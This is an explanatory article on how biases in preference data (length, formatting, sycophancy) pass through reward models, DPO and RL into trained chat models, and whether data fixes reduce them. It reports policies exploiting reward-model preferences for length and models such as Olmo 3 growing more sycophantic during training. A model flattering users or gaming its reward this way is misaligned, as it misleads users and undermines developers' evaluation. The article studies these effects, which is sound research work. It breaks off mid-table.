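# Do Fixes to Preference Data Change How Trained AI Models Behave?

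## What is a preference-data fix, and how could it change a trained model?

Companies train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude in stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing it. Preference training usually follows. People, or another AI model, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to write more answers like the ones picked. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

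Audits have found that the comparisons favor length, heavy formatting, a confident tone and agreement with the user, which have little to do with quality. Lambert (2025) warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such biases pass easily into the finished model and that some are much harder to remove than others. Developers can detect a preference for long or formatted answers fairly easily. A preference for agreement reflects a human tendency, and few developers would think to cover it in their instructions to labelers.

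A preference-data fix is a change to the comparisons used to train a model, made in the hope that the model will behave better. It is not obvious that it will, because there are several training steps between the comparisons and the model's behavior, and some of them can turn a slight bias in the data into a strong tendency in the model.

### One comparison on its way through training

Preference data is made up of preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". In the classic set-up, a paid labeler reads both answers and picks one. Some early projects let labelers rate how strongly they preferred it on an eight-point scale, but reduced the rating to a win or loss before training. "Chosen" therefore means only "better than the other answer", and as Lambert points out, both answers may be wrong.

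Many pairs now involve no human labeler. In UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, a strong language model, called a judge in this role, rated other models' answers. For most of the pairs used to train Olmo 3, an open model, the Allen Institute for AI took the chosen answer from Qwen3 32B, a fairly large model, and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a very small one, so the label records which model wrote the answer. Public human preference data remain scarce. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected them.

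To turn wins and losses into something a computer can optimize, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it in this form:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is a score called the reward. The left side is the probability that a labeler picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. It depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 1, it is about 73%.

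Nobody observes the rewards directly, so the developer trains a reward model to estimate them. This is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The symbol $y_w$ stands for the chosen answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns a gap into a probability. The loss is large wherever the reward model scores the rejected answer higher. The formula has no term for quality, so if length helps to predict the labels, a reward model that gives points for length will fit them better. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes systematic bias in the reward to bias in the labels, which means that even a reward model that fits the labels perfectly will have it. In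 tasks where a program can check the answer, by contrast, the paper attributes a biased reward to a badly written check.

Next the developer uses the reward model to train the policy, the model that actually writes the answers. The aim is a high reward without drifting too far from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

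In this expression $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from (usually the SFT model), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's own answers. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The whole second term is the KL penalty and $\beta$ is its weight. The smaller the weight, the harder training pursues the reward. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO and GRPO search for a good solution by trial and error, but the ideal solution has an exact form:

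$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one and cancels when we compare two answers. The odds between two answers therefore equal their starting odds multiplied by $e$ raised to the reward gap divided by $\beta$. When $\beta$ is small, even a small reward gap can change the odds a lot.

A developer can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work through a case with two possible answers that the model is equally likely to write. The system keeps the lower-reward answer only if all $n$ draws produce it, so it keeps the higher-reward answer with probability $1 - 1/2^n$. The size of the reward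 gap doesn't affect this probability, because best-of-n uses only the ranking.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the ideal policy so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy, and put the result back into the Bradley–Terry model. That gives a loss the developer can minimize directly on the pairs:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

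The symbols are the same as before. Each logarithm shows how much more likely an answer has become since the start of training, and $\beta$ times that logarithm serves as the reward. Minimizing the loss widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers, but it doesn't necessarily make the chosen answer more likely. Lambert describes runs in which both answers lose probability and the rejected one loses more. The lost probability must go to answers that appear in neither column, and researchers do not understand the effects of this well. Editing the pairs may therefore change behavior that the pairs don't show.

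### How a small lean becomes a strong habit

Suppose that two answers to a prompt are equally good and that the starting model is equally likely to write either. One is longer, and labelers choose it 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. With a KL weight of 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the even starting odds by $e^{\ln(1.5)/0.1} = 1.5^{10}$, which gives odds of about 58 to 1. The trained model therefore writes the longer answer about 98% of the time, even though labelers chose it only 60% of the time.

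Suppose a fix halves the excess, so that labelers choose the longer answer only 55% of the time. The reward gap also halves, to about 0.20, and anyone testing the reward model would report good progress. But the policy still writes the longer answer about 88% of the time, and the effect disappears only when labelers' choices are split 50-50.

| Longer answer chosen in the data | Reward gap | Policy writes it, KL weight 1 | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.04 | Best of 4 |
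|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | 99% | 94% |
| 53% | 0.12 | 53% | 77% | 95% | 94% |
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 73% | 94% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At a KL weight of 1, the policy reproduces the split in the data. Below that, it exaggerates the split. With best-of-n, even a 51% lean produces the same behavior as a 60% lean, because both rank the answers the same way. In the ideal case, DPO leads to the same 58 to 1 ratio as KL-penalized training, because its loss has the same optimum. A fix that overshoots is exaggerated too. If it leaves the longer answer with 45% of the choices, the model writes the *shorter* one 88% of the time.

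The starting figure of 60% is realistic. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of length in RLHF, counted how often the longer answer was preferred in three public datasets. The shares were 55.7% for WebGPT (human labels), 59.6% for a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange (user votes) and 63.1% for RLCD (machine-made pairs). Some of those answers were longer because they contained more of what the reader needed, and a developer would want to keep the preference for them. The example's target is 50% because it assumes that the two answers are equally good. The study's standard KL weight was 0.04.

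The same arithmetic applies to other biases. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider labelers whose judgment shifts under stress. If stressed labelers provide a fifth of the labels, and stress moves their choices by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not help, because a consistent bias does not average out. They add that the size of the effect in real systems remains unmeasured. The same caution applies to the 60% example.

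Unlike the ideal case, real training stops before reaching the optimum. One reward model also has to score millions of different answers, so it fits none of the pairs exactly. Most pairs get a single label, so the 60% appears only across thousands of them. The KL weight means little without the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing the KL weight by it (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*). The example therefore cannot predict how much a given fix will do, but it does explain why partly correcting the data may leave behavior almost unchanged.

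### What counts as a data fix

Developers have several ways to change the pairs.

- They can balance them. Singhal and colleagues sorted pairs by the difference in length between the two answers and discarded some from the larger side, until a chosen answer was as likely to be 20 tokens shorter than its rival as 20 tokens longer. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)
- They can filter out pairs that look unreliable or teach the wrong lesson. One filter in the same study kept roughly half the data, dropping the examples that an earlier reward model had found easy.
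- They can relabel, using more careful people, better instructions or a stronger judge. Lambert mentions a related question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman: should someone other than the author of the prompt pick the winner, so that agreement with the author earns nothing?
- They can add pairs. A counterfactual pair comes from rewriting an answer so that one feature changes and the rest stays the same. For instance, a developer pads a good answer with filler and marks the padded version as rejected.
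- They can change which models write the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 15 DPO models, each trained on answers from a different pair of models.

All of these fixes leave the training procedure unchanged. Other remedies keep the pairs and change the procedure. Singhal and colleagues tried several, including tripling the KL weight to 0.12, subtracting a length penalty from the reward, and replacing overlong answers during training. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for DPO in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, where "data strategy" is one branch of the field and changes to the constraint that holds the policy near its starting point are another. If a developer cleans the data and raises the KL weight in the same run, and the answers get shorter,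 the data cleaning may have contributed nothing to the change.

Changes to scoring alter a model's published score without changing the model itself. A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model's answers would win if both sides' answers were equally long. Style control removes the estimated effect of length and formatting from a leaderboard score.

### Four places to look for an effect

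The easiest place to check a fix is the dataset. After balancing answer lengths, for example, one can count how often the longer answer is preferred. For less visible features, a count can mislead badly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a search of Olmo 3's DPO pairs for sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy. A judge flagged fewer than 1% of the examples, and it flagged rejected answers more often than chosen ones. Yet Olmo 3 became markedly more sycophantic during DPO. Because a dataset can look clean and still make a model more sycophantic, a cleaner-looking dataset is weak evidence that a fix will change the model's behavior.

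Researchers can next test the reward model, checking whether it predicts held-out labels or whether padding an answer raises its score. These tests use a fixed set of answers, but training then pushes the policy to write new answers that score well. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a better test set cannot solve this problem. They construct four cases that have identical scores on the fixed answers and differ only in the starting model. After training, one policy improves without picking up a new bias, another improves but picks up a different bias, a third shifts its bias elsewhere with no gain in quality, and the fourth overcorrects and gets worse. Even knowing the true quality of every test answer would not help distinguish these cases. They also surveyed 30 published remedies for such biases and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out the bad outcomes.

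A fix works only if it improves the policy, the trained model itself. To check this, researchers measure the length, correctness or sycophancy of the model's answers. They also need to measure properties the fix was not meant to change. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a length penalty, which changes the reward rather than the data, and ran every setting with four random seeds. Average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the confidence the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a team that tracked only length and multiple-choice scores would have judged the penalty a success. The mechanism is not specific to penalties, so a data fix could plausibly have the same side effects.

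Finally, user satisfaction is the hardest thing to measure and need not follow from the rest. Lambert recalls a series of models from 2023 and 2024 that made large gains on chat benchmarks scored by a judge, but not proportional gains on Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous answers.

### What a fair test requires

The cleanest evidence comes from a matched comparison of two training runs that differ only in the preference data. Both must start from the same model, since Lamparth and colleagues prove that the starting model alone can determine how a correction turns out. Both must also use the same settings, chosen with the same effort. Lambert advises teams to try about ten learning rates for a new base model, run several seeds on the best few settings and keep the strongest result. This is sound practice for building a product, but in an experiment, a team that does this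 for the corrected data and reuses an old baseline will credit the fix with gains that came from the extra attempts.

Filtering and balancing also shrink the dataset, which can change a model regardless of which pairs were removed. A control run that drops the same number of pairs at random can account for this. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) is a good example, although it stops at the reward model. For each country in the data, the control used a random sample as large as the filtered set, and the draw was repeated three times. Random removal sometimes did harm, so comparing the filtered set only with the full one would have confused the effect of filtering with the effect of having less data. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared a method for actively selecting pairs with random selection in DPO, across several models, datasets and judges, and found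 that random selection was a strong competitor.

Another control is to randomize the labels. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) compares four ways of building pairs, one of which picks two valid answers at random and randomly labels one of them as chosen. All four versions use the same 1,513 prompts, base model and DPO settings, with three seeds each. The random version shows how much DPO changes a model even when the labels carry no information. It does not measure the effect of dataset size, so a study of filtering should also include the size-matched control.

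Several seeds are necessary because training and testing are both noisy. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples. The Olmo 3 developers re-ran their tests on the same finished models. According to Lambert, the standard deviation was 1.24 points on AlpacaEval 3, a chat benchmark, and 0.22 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Retraining the model with another seed adds variation that these figures don't include, so a one-point gain on a chat benchmark from a single pair of runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

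Finally, the evaluator should not share the bias that the fix is meant to remove. Singhal and colleagues scored their models with simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, and warned that these might favor longer answers. On WebGPT, a policy trained with the learned reward model beat the SFT model 58% of the time, and a policy trained only on a reward for length beat it 56% of the time. Length alone did not determine the annotators' choices, since picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer text but won only 48% of the time. Still, an evaluator that favors length will give a successful length fix a lower score for making answers shorter. Token counts, questions with checkable answers, and ratings from people who do not know which model wrote each answer are safer, and a careful study uses more than one of them.

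## If a fix corrects the reward model, does the trained model follow?

Studies of preference-data fixes often stop at the reward model, which takes far fewer resources to test than a policy. They then assume that if the reward model no longer favors padding or flattery, the policy should stop producing them too. Where the experiments below do train a policy, they correct the reward model by some means other than changing its data.

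### A data fix tested only on reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to correct five biases in reward models: toward length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They first measured each bias with counterfactual pairs. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any marks of machine rewriting appear in both and roughly cancel. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

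They then calculated two numbers for each feature:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] \qquad\quad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

Here $\Delta s_i$ is the reward for the exaggerated answer minus the reward for the plain one, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The symbol $h_i$ is 1 if most people preferred the exaggerated answer. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the exaggerated answer higher. The target for skew is the human rate, which need not be 50%. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the answer the reward model scores higher is not the one most people preferred. Skew can match the human rate even when miscalibration is high. For example, if people prefer the exaggerated answer in 50 pairs out of 100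 and the reward model scores it higher only in the *other* 50, both skews are 50% and miscalibration is 100%.

The four tested reward models all learned from Skywork, a public collection of roughly 80,000 preference pairs. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features and was above 50%, worse than chance, for jargon and vagueness. The training data favored these features much less than the reward models did. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer used jargon, labelers chose it 54.4% of the time. On the counterfactual pairs, the features had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and a moderate positive one with the reward models' choices (+0.36). So some exaggeration seems to happen before policy training begins.

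Bharadwaj and colleagues fixed the data by adding pairs. They found Skywork pairs in which neither answer showed the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it, keeping the chosen answer as the winner. They mixed in some ordinary pairs from Arena, the public voting site, and fine-tuned the reward models on the combined set. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, were essentially unchanged.

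The average combines lower miscalibration on three biases with higher miscalibration on two. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. The original reward models already favored sycophantic answers less often than people did, and favored lists about as often, so reducing both preferences moved the models away from the human rates.

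This outcome is likely because the answer with the feature always loses in the added pairs. A reward model can fit such pairs by learning to penalize lists, when the aim was for lists to stop affecting its scores. The losing answer had also lost to the same alternative before the rewrite, so the pair mixes the feature with an existing difference in quality.

I would not read much into the rise for sycophancy, though.

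With 100 pairs per feature, 3.8 points is about four pairs for each reward model. Miscalibration is also a debatable measure for sycophancy. People picked the sycophantic version about half the time, and miscalibration counts an error whenever a reward model marks down flattery that people liked, even though a developer trying to reduce sycophancy may want it marked down.

Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy, and their two measures are not enough to predict how one would behave. Both record which answer scores higher but not by how much, and the size of that gap matters in training with a KL penalty.

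### An inserted phrase, and policies trained for length

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, keep the pairs as they are and change how the reward model learns from them. Their objective is

$$\max\; I(\text{choice};\, x, y_1, y_2) - \lambda\, I(\text{choice};\, b)$$

where "choice" is the reward model's prediction of the winner and $b$ is a label for the unwanted feature, such as which answer is longer. $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It is zero only when the two are independent, so it also picks up relationships that an ordinary correlation misses. In practice, a small side network tries to work out $b$ from the reward model's internal representation of the two answers, and the reward model pays a penalty when the side network succeeds. The weight $\lambda$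 sets the size of the penalty.

To create a sycophancy bias, they inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right." into a share of the training pairs, sometimes in the chosen answer and sometimes in the rejected one. They then tested whether the reward model still picked the better answer when the phrase appeared in the worse one. The table gives accuracy when 80% of the training pairs contained the phrase.

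| Phrase placed in the chosen answer | Standard training, clean test | Standard training, phrase in worse answer | With penalty, clean test | With penalty, phrase in worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 82.3% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 90.3% |
| 70% | 86.4% | 79.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

In the hardest case, the bottom row, the penalty raised accuracy from 79.7% to 86.2%. The columns for standard training are more relevant to data fixes, because only the data differ between the rows. When the phrase appeared equally often on both sides, the standard reward model did almost as well with the phrase as without it, so balancing the pairs had nearly removed the phrase's effect without special training. Real sycophancy would be harder to find and balance than a fixed phrase, because it takes many forms and a developer would first have to recognize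 it.

A formatting test in the same study includes an actual data fix. Li and colleagues added a few pairs in which the bold or list version of an answer was marked as better for no good reason. These made up about 2% of the data, yet the resulting reward model favored bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. Removing the format-biased pairs lowered these rates to 49.0% and 52.5%. Accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench also fell, by about 4 to 8 points. Li and colleagues did not test removing the same number of pairs at random, so the cause of that loss is unclear.

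These results all concern reward models, and the study's experiments on trained policies cover only length. Li and colleagues used PPO to train two Llama models with several reward models, including their own. On the Arena-Hard chat benchmark, the newer Llama averaged 679 tokens per answer with their reward model, compared with 754 for the baseline and 722 with a rival method for removing length bias. Average accuracy on nine other benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 66.2%, although most of that gain came from a single trivia test, which rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. Adding the penalty to DPO also shortened answers, from 701 tokens to 685 for one model and from 437 to 405 for the other.

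The reward model behind the 679-token policy was still far from neutral on length. Its scores had a correlation of 0.468 with answer length, compared with 0.533 after standard training. Both the reward model and the policy changed modestly.

*RM-Bench*, a 2024 benchmark, includes "hard" pairs, in which the better answer has the plainer style, and "easy" pairs, in which it has the fancier one. Increasing the penalty weight from 1 to 10 raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 47.9% to 64.4% but lowered it on the easy pairs from 88.9% to 74.9%. A reward model can therefore improve on hard pairs simply by favoring plain answers.

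### A corrected reward model that changed the policy

The closest thing to a matched comparison comes from Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, published in September 2026. Their method leaves the preference data alone and edits a finished reward model. The last layer of such a model calculates the reward as $r = w^\top h + b$, where $h$ is a list of numbers representing the prompt and answer, $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. For each feature, such as length or sycophancy, they estimate the direction $C$ in which $h$ moves as the feature increases. They then remove some of the weight along that direction:

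$$w' = w - \lambda\, \frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\, C$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the new weights are orthogonal to $C$, and the reward no longer changes linearly with the method's internal measure of the feature. For each feature, Liu and colleagues chose the edit that changed the rewards most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 points. The full version combines up to four edits.

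Across five reward models, the edits raised accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Fine-tuning the same models on counterfactual pairs, which is a data fix, raised it by only 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 points. Two of the benchmarks use pairs in which the better answer is plainer or shorter, so a reward model that had come to prefer short answers would also do well on them. The hard pairs in *RM-Bench* have the same weakness.

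The policy runs help rule that out. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO, once with an original Mistral-7B reward model and once with its edited version. For each model, both runs used the same starting weights, prompts, KL penalty and training schedule. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers to 100 held-out prompts, under instructions not to reward length, formatting or a confident tone.

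| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly wordy | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

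Qwen's answers grew by 57 words with the original reward model and by 11 with the edited one, so the edit prevented about four-fifths of the growth. Llama's answers ended up slightly shorter than before training. Quality was higher for Qwen and the same for Llama, so keeping answers shorter does not appear to have made them worse.

The sycophancy result is weaker because the behavior was rare. On 100 prompts, Qwen's drop from 8% to 4% is a difference of four answers, which could easily be chance. Across both policies, the judge flagged 19 of 200 answers with the original reward model and 7 of 200 with the edited one. That difference is more convincing, but it comes from one run per condition, and another seed might change it. The prompts were also ordinary Arena questions, not ones designed to elicit flattery.

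Liu and colleagues also tested best-of-n selection with 16, 64 and 256 candidates. The edited reward model's picks were 10% to 17% shorter than the original's and were judged equal or slightly higher in quality in all six comparisons.

So a correction to a reward model can carry over to the policy trained with it. Liu and colleagues did not test whether a *data* correction would do the same, since they trained no policy with the reward models they had fine-tuned on counterfactual pairs. Those reward models had improved less on average than the edited ones. The Mistral model used for the policy runs was also a favorable case, because it gained more from editing than the other four models on two of the three benchmarks.

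### How well do reward-model scores predict policies?

Researchers cannot establish how reliable the link is from a single successful transfer. They need to score many reward models and measure the resulting policies.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to test this. They trained copies of one language model with different reward models and had the public vote on the trained models' answers on Arena. They then checked which tests of the reward models had predicted the votes. Their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines 16,038 human votes with 2,555 prompts whose answers can be checked. Each of those prompts comes with 32 answers from the same model, because a reward model used in training has to tell apart similar answers from one source.

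They report a correlation of 0.77 with the outcomes on Arena. Squared, that is about 0.59, so even a good predictor left roughly two-fifths of the variation unexplained. Among top reward models, the correlation for RewardBench was negative, with higher scores going with less popular policies. This weakens the main evidence in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that the fix did no general harm, which was an unchanged RewardBench score. Bharadwaj and colleagues themselves call RewardBench a coarse measure of usefulness.

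Frick and colleagues also found that, on a set of programming problems, many reward models picked worse answers as the number of candidates grew. Having more candidates makes it more likely that one is correct, but also that the reward model mistakenly gives a wrong one a high score.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a successor to RewardBench, did better. It is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In most of the test, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing earns 25%. One part, which bears directly on bias, asks questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It checks whether the reward model's scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. A reward model with strong preferences among equally good answers would push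 a policy toward an arbitrary habit.

Malik and colleagues tested over 100 reward models and found that benchmark scores strongly predicted results in best-of-n sampling. *RM-Bench* (2024) shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Reward models that scored higher on it picked better answers from a 13-billion-parameter model's attempts at coding and math problems. This is expected, because best-of-n and these benchmarks both require a reward model to choose from a list of finished answers.

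*RewardBench 2* scores predicted policy quality much less well for PPO, which changes the policy. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. A low score was a useful warning, but above a certain level a higher score brought little improvement. The trained policy could also be much worse when it and the reward model came from different model lineages, even if the reward model had an excellent score. Malik and colleagues therefore advise against simply choosing the reward model at the top of the leaderboard.

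These correlations concern overall quality, but the success of a data fix aimed at a particular habit depends on how the reward model's preference for that habit affects the policy. The correlations do not show whether a reward model that favors sycophancy 10 points less will produce a policy that flatters 10 points less, or any less.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Part of the explanation is that accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, while learning also depends on how far apart the rewards are. Razin and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly the same reward to all the answers a policy tends to write, a condition called low reward variance.

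A case with two answers illustrates the point. Suppose that a policy writes the better answer with probability $p$ and the worse one otherwise, and that their rewards differ by $\Delta$. Let $\theta$ be the number inside the policy that controls $p$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The push that training gives to $\theta$ at the start is

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

and the reward variance is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$. With $p = 0.5$ and a reward gap of 1, the push is 0.25. If the gap is 0.1, the push is only 0.025, although the reward model still ranks the two answers correctly every time. If the gap is 1 but the policy writes the better answer just 1% of the time, the push is about 0.01. Good judgment about answers that the policy hardly ever writes is of little use.

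The paper shows that a more accurate reward model can train a policy less effectively than a less accurate one if its rewards are too close together. It also shows that no reward model is best for every policy, because the same one can give widely different rewards to one policy's answers and similar rewards to another's. A benchmark that tests the reward model alone cannot detect either problem.

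In the earlier example, halving labelers' lean toward longer answers barely changed the ideal policy. The theory suggests that such a partial fix may do more in a short training run, because halving the reward gap also halves the initial push toward longer answers, and real training stops before the model reaches the ideal policy. The lean toward longer answers may return if the developer continues training. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, usually rescale the rewards for each prompt, which weakens the short-run benefit.

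When a corrected reward model leaves a policy close to where it started, the policy may also just have learned more slowly. In the *BiasReducer* experiment, Qwen's answer length was 274 words before training and 285 after training with the edited reward model. Slower learning is an unlikely explanation, because Qwen's quality rose more with the edited reward model than with the original, and Llama became less wordy than it had been before training. A study that reported only answer length could not have ruled out slower learning.

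### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Fixing the preference data may also leave some of a reward model's faults in place, because not all of them come from that data. Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that some of its value biases come from that model.

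Researchers asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in the vocabulary as a possible reply. Across 54 versions of such questions, reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". An earlier comparison used two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom", and the one built on Gemma to variants of "Love". The underlying language models already differed in the same way before any reward training.

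To see whether preference data could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap narrowed early, leveled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. With a second dataset, they varied the amount from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More data narrowed the gap, and roughly 100,000 pairs or more seemed necessary to offset the difference between these two models. With Qwen, another model family, a gap remained even after 100,000 pairs. Two public reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, their developers had used a training method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, and it may have preserved the model's leanings too.

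Christian and colleagues did not train policies, and their test uses one-word answers about values, not length or sycophancy. Still, something similar may apply to length. In the Skywork data that Li and colleagues used, the chosen texts were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt), but the standard reward model trained on them gave higher scores to longer answers. This does not prove that the preference came from pretraining, because averages can hide patterns within the data. It does mean that a reward model can favor longer answers even when its training data does not favor them overall.

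This limits what new pairs can correct. They change the reward model most where they provide evidence, and elsewhere it may rely on what it learned in pretraining. The same corrected dataset could therefore work on one model family and fail on another. Switching the reward model to a family with more suitable tendencies also carries a risk, since Malik and colleagues found that policies can perform worse when the reward model comes from a different lineage.

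## Does correcting for length in the data make models write shorter answers?

Several teams have trained policies on preference data corrected for length, the easiest bias to measure because a program can count tokens. In most cases the policies wrote shorter answers, with reductions ranging from about an eighth to nearly half. The shorter answers were sometimes better than the longer ones and sometimes worse.

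### How much of the early gain was length

Singhal and colleagues did the early work in 2023, using PPO and a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Ordinary preference training lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on the Stack Exchange questions and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To find out how much of the higher reward came from length alone, they sorted answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Better content would raise the reward even among answers of the same length. These within-group gains made up 2% of the total increase on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange.

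They then dropped the reward model and rewarded length directly:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length: 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly that length earns 1, and a longer or shorter one earns less. The formula ignores content, yet training on it beat the SFT model about as often as ordinary training did: 56% versus 58% on WebGPT, 59% versus 58% on Stack Exchange and 64% versus 63% on RLCD.

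On WebGPT, the policy trained on this formula averaged 118 tokens, compared with 230 for the policy trained with the learned reward model. The policy with longer answers had a win rate about two points higher, but the simulated annotators who judged the answers may favor length.

Whether preference training lengthens answers depends on what the labels reward. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on harmlessness labels, for which a short refusal is often the preferred answer. Its rewards correlated with answer length at about −0.3, and a policy trained with it did not write longer answers.

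### Balancing the pairs

The most direct data fix is to balance the pairs by length. The table compares the results with ordinary training. The win rate is against the ordinary policy, so 50% would be a tie.

| Dataset | Reward-model accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Tokens before training | Tokens, ordinary data | Tokens, balanced data | Win rate, balanced |
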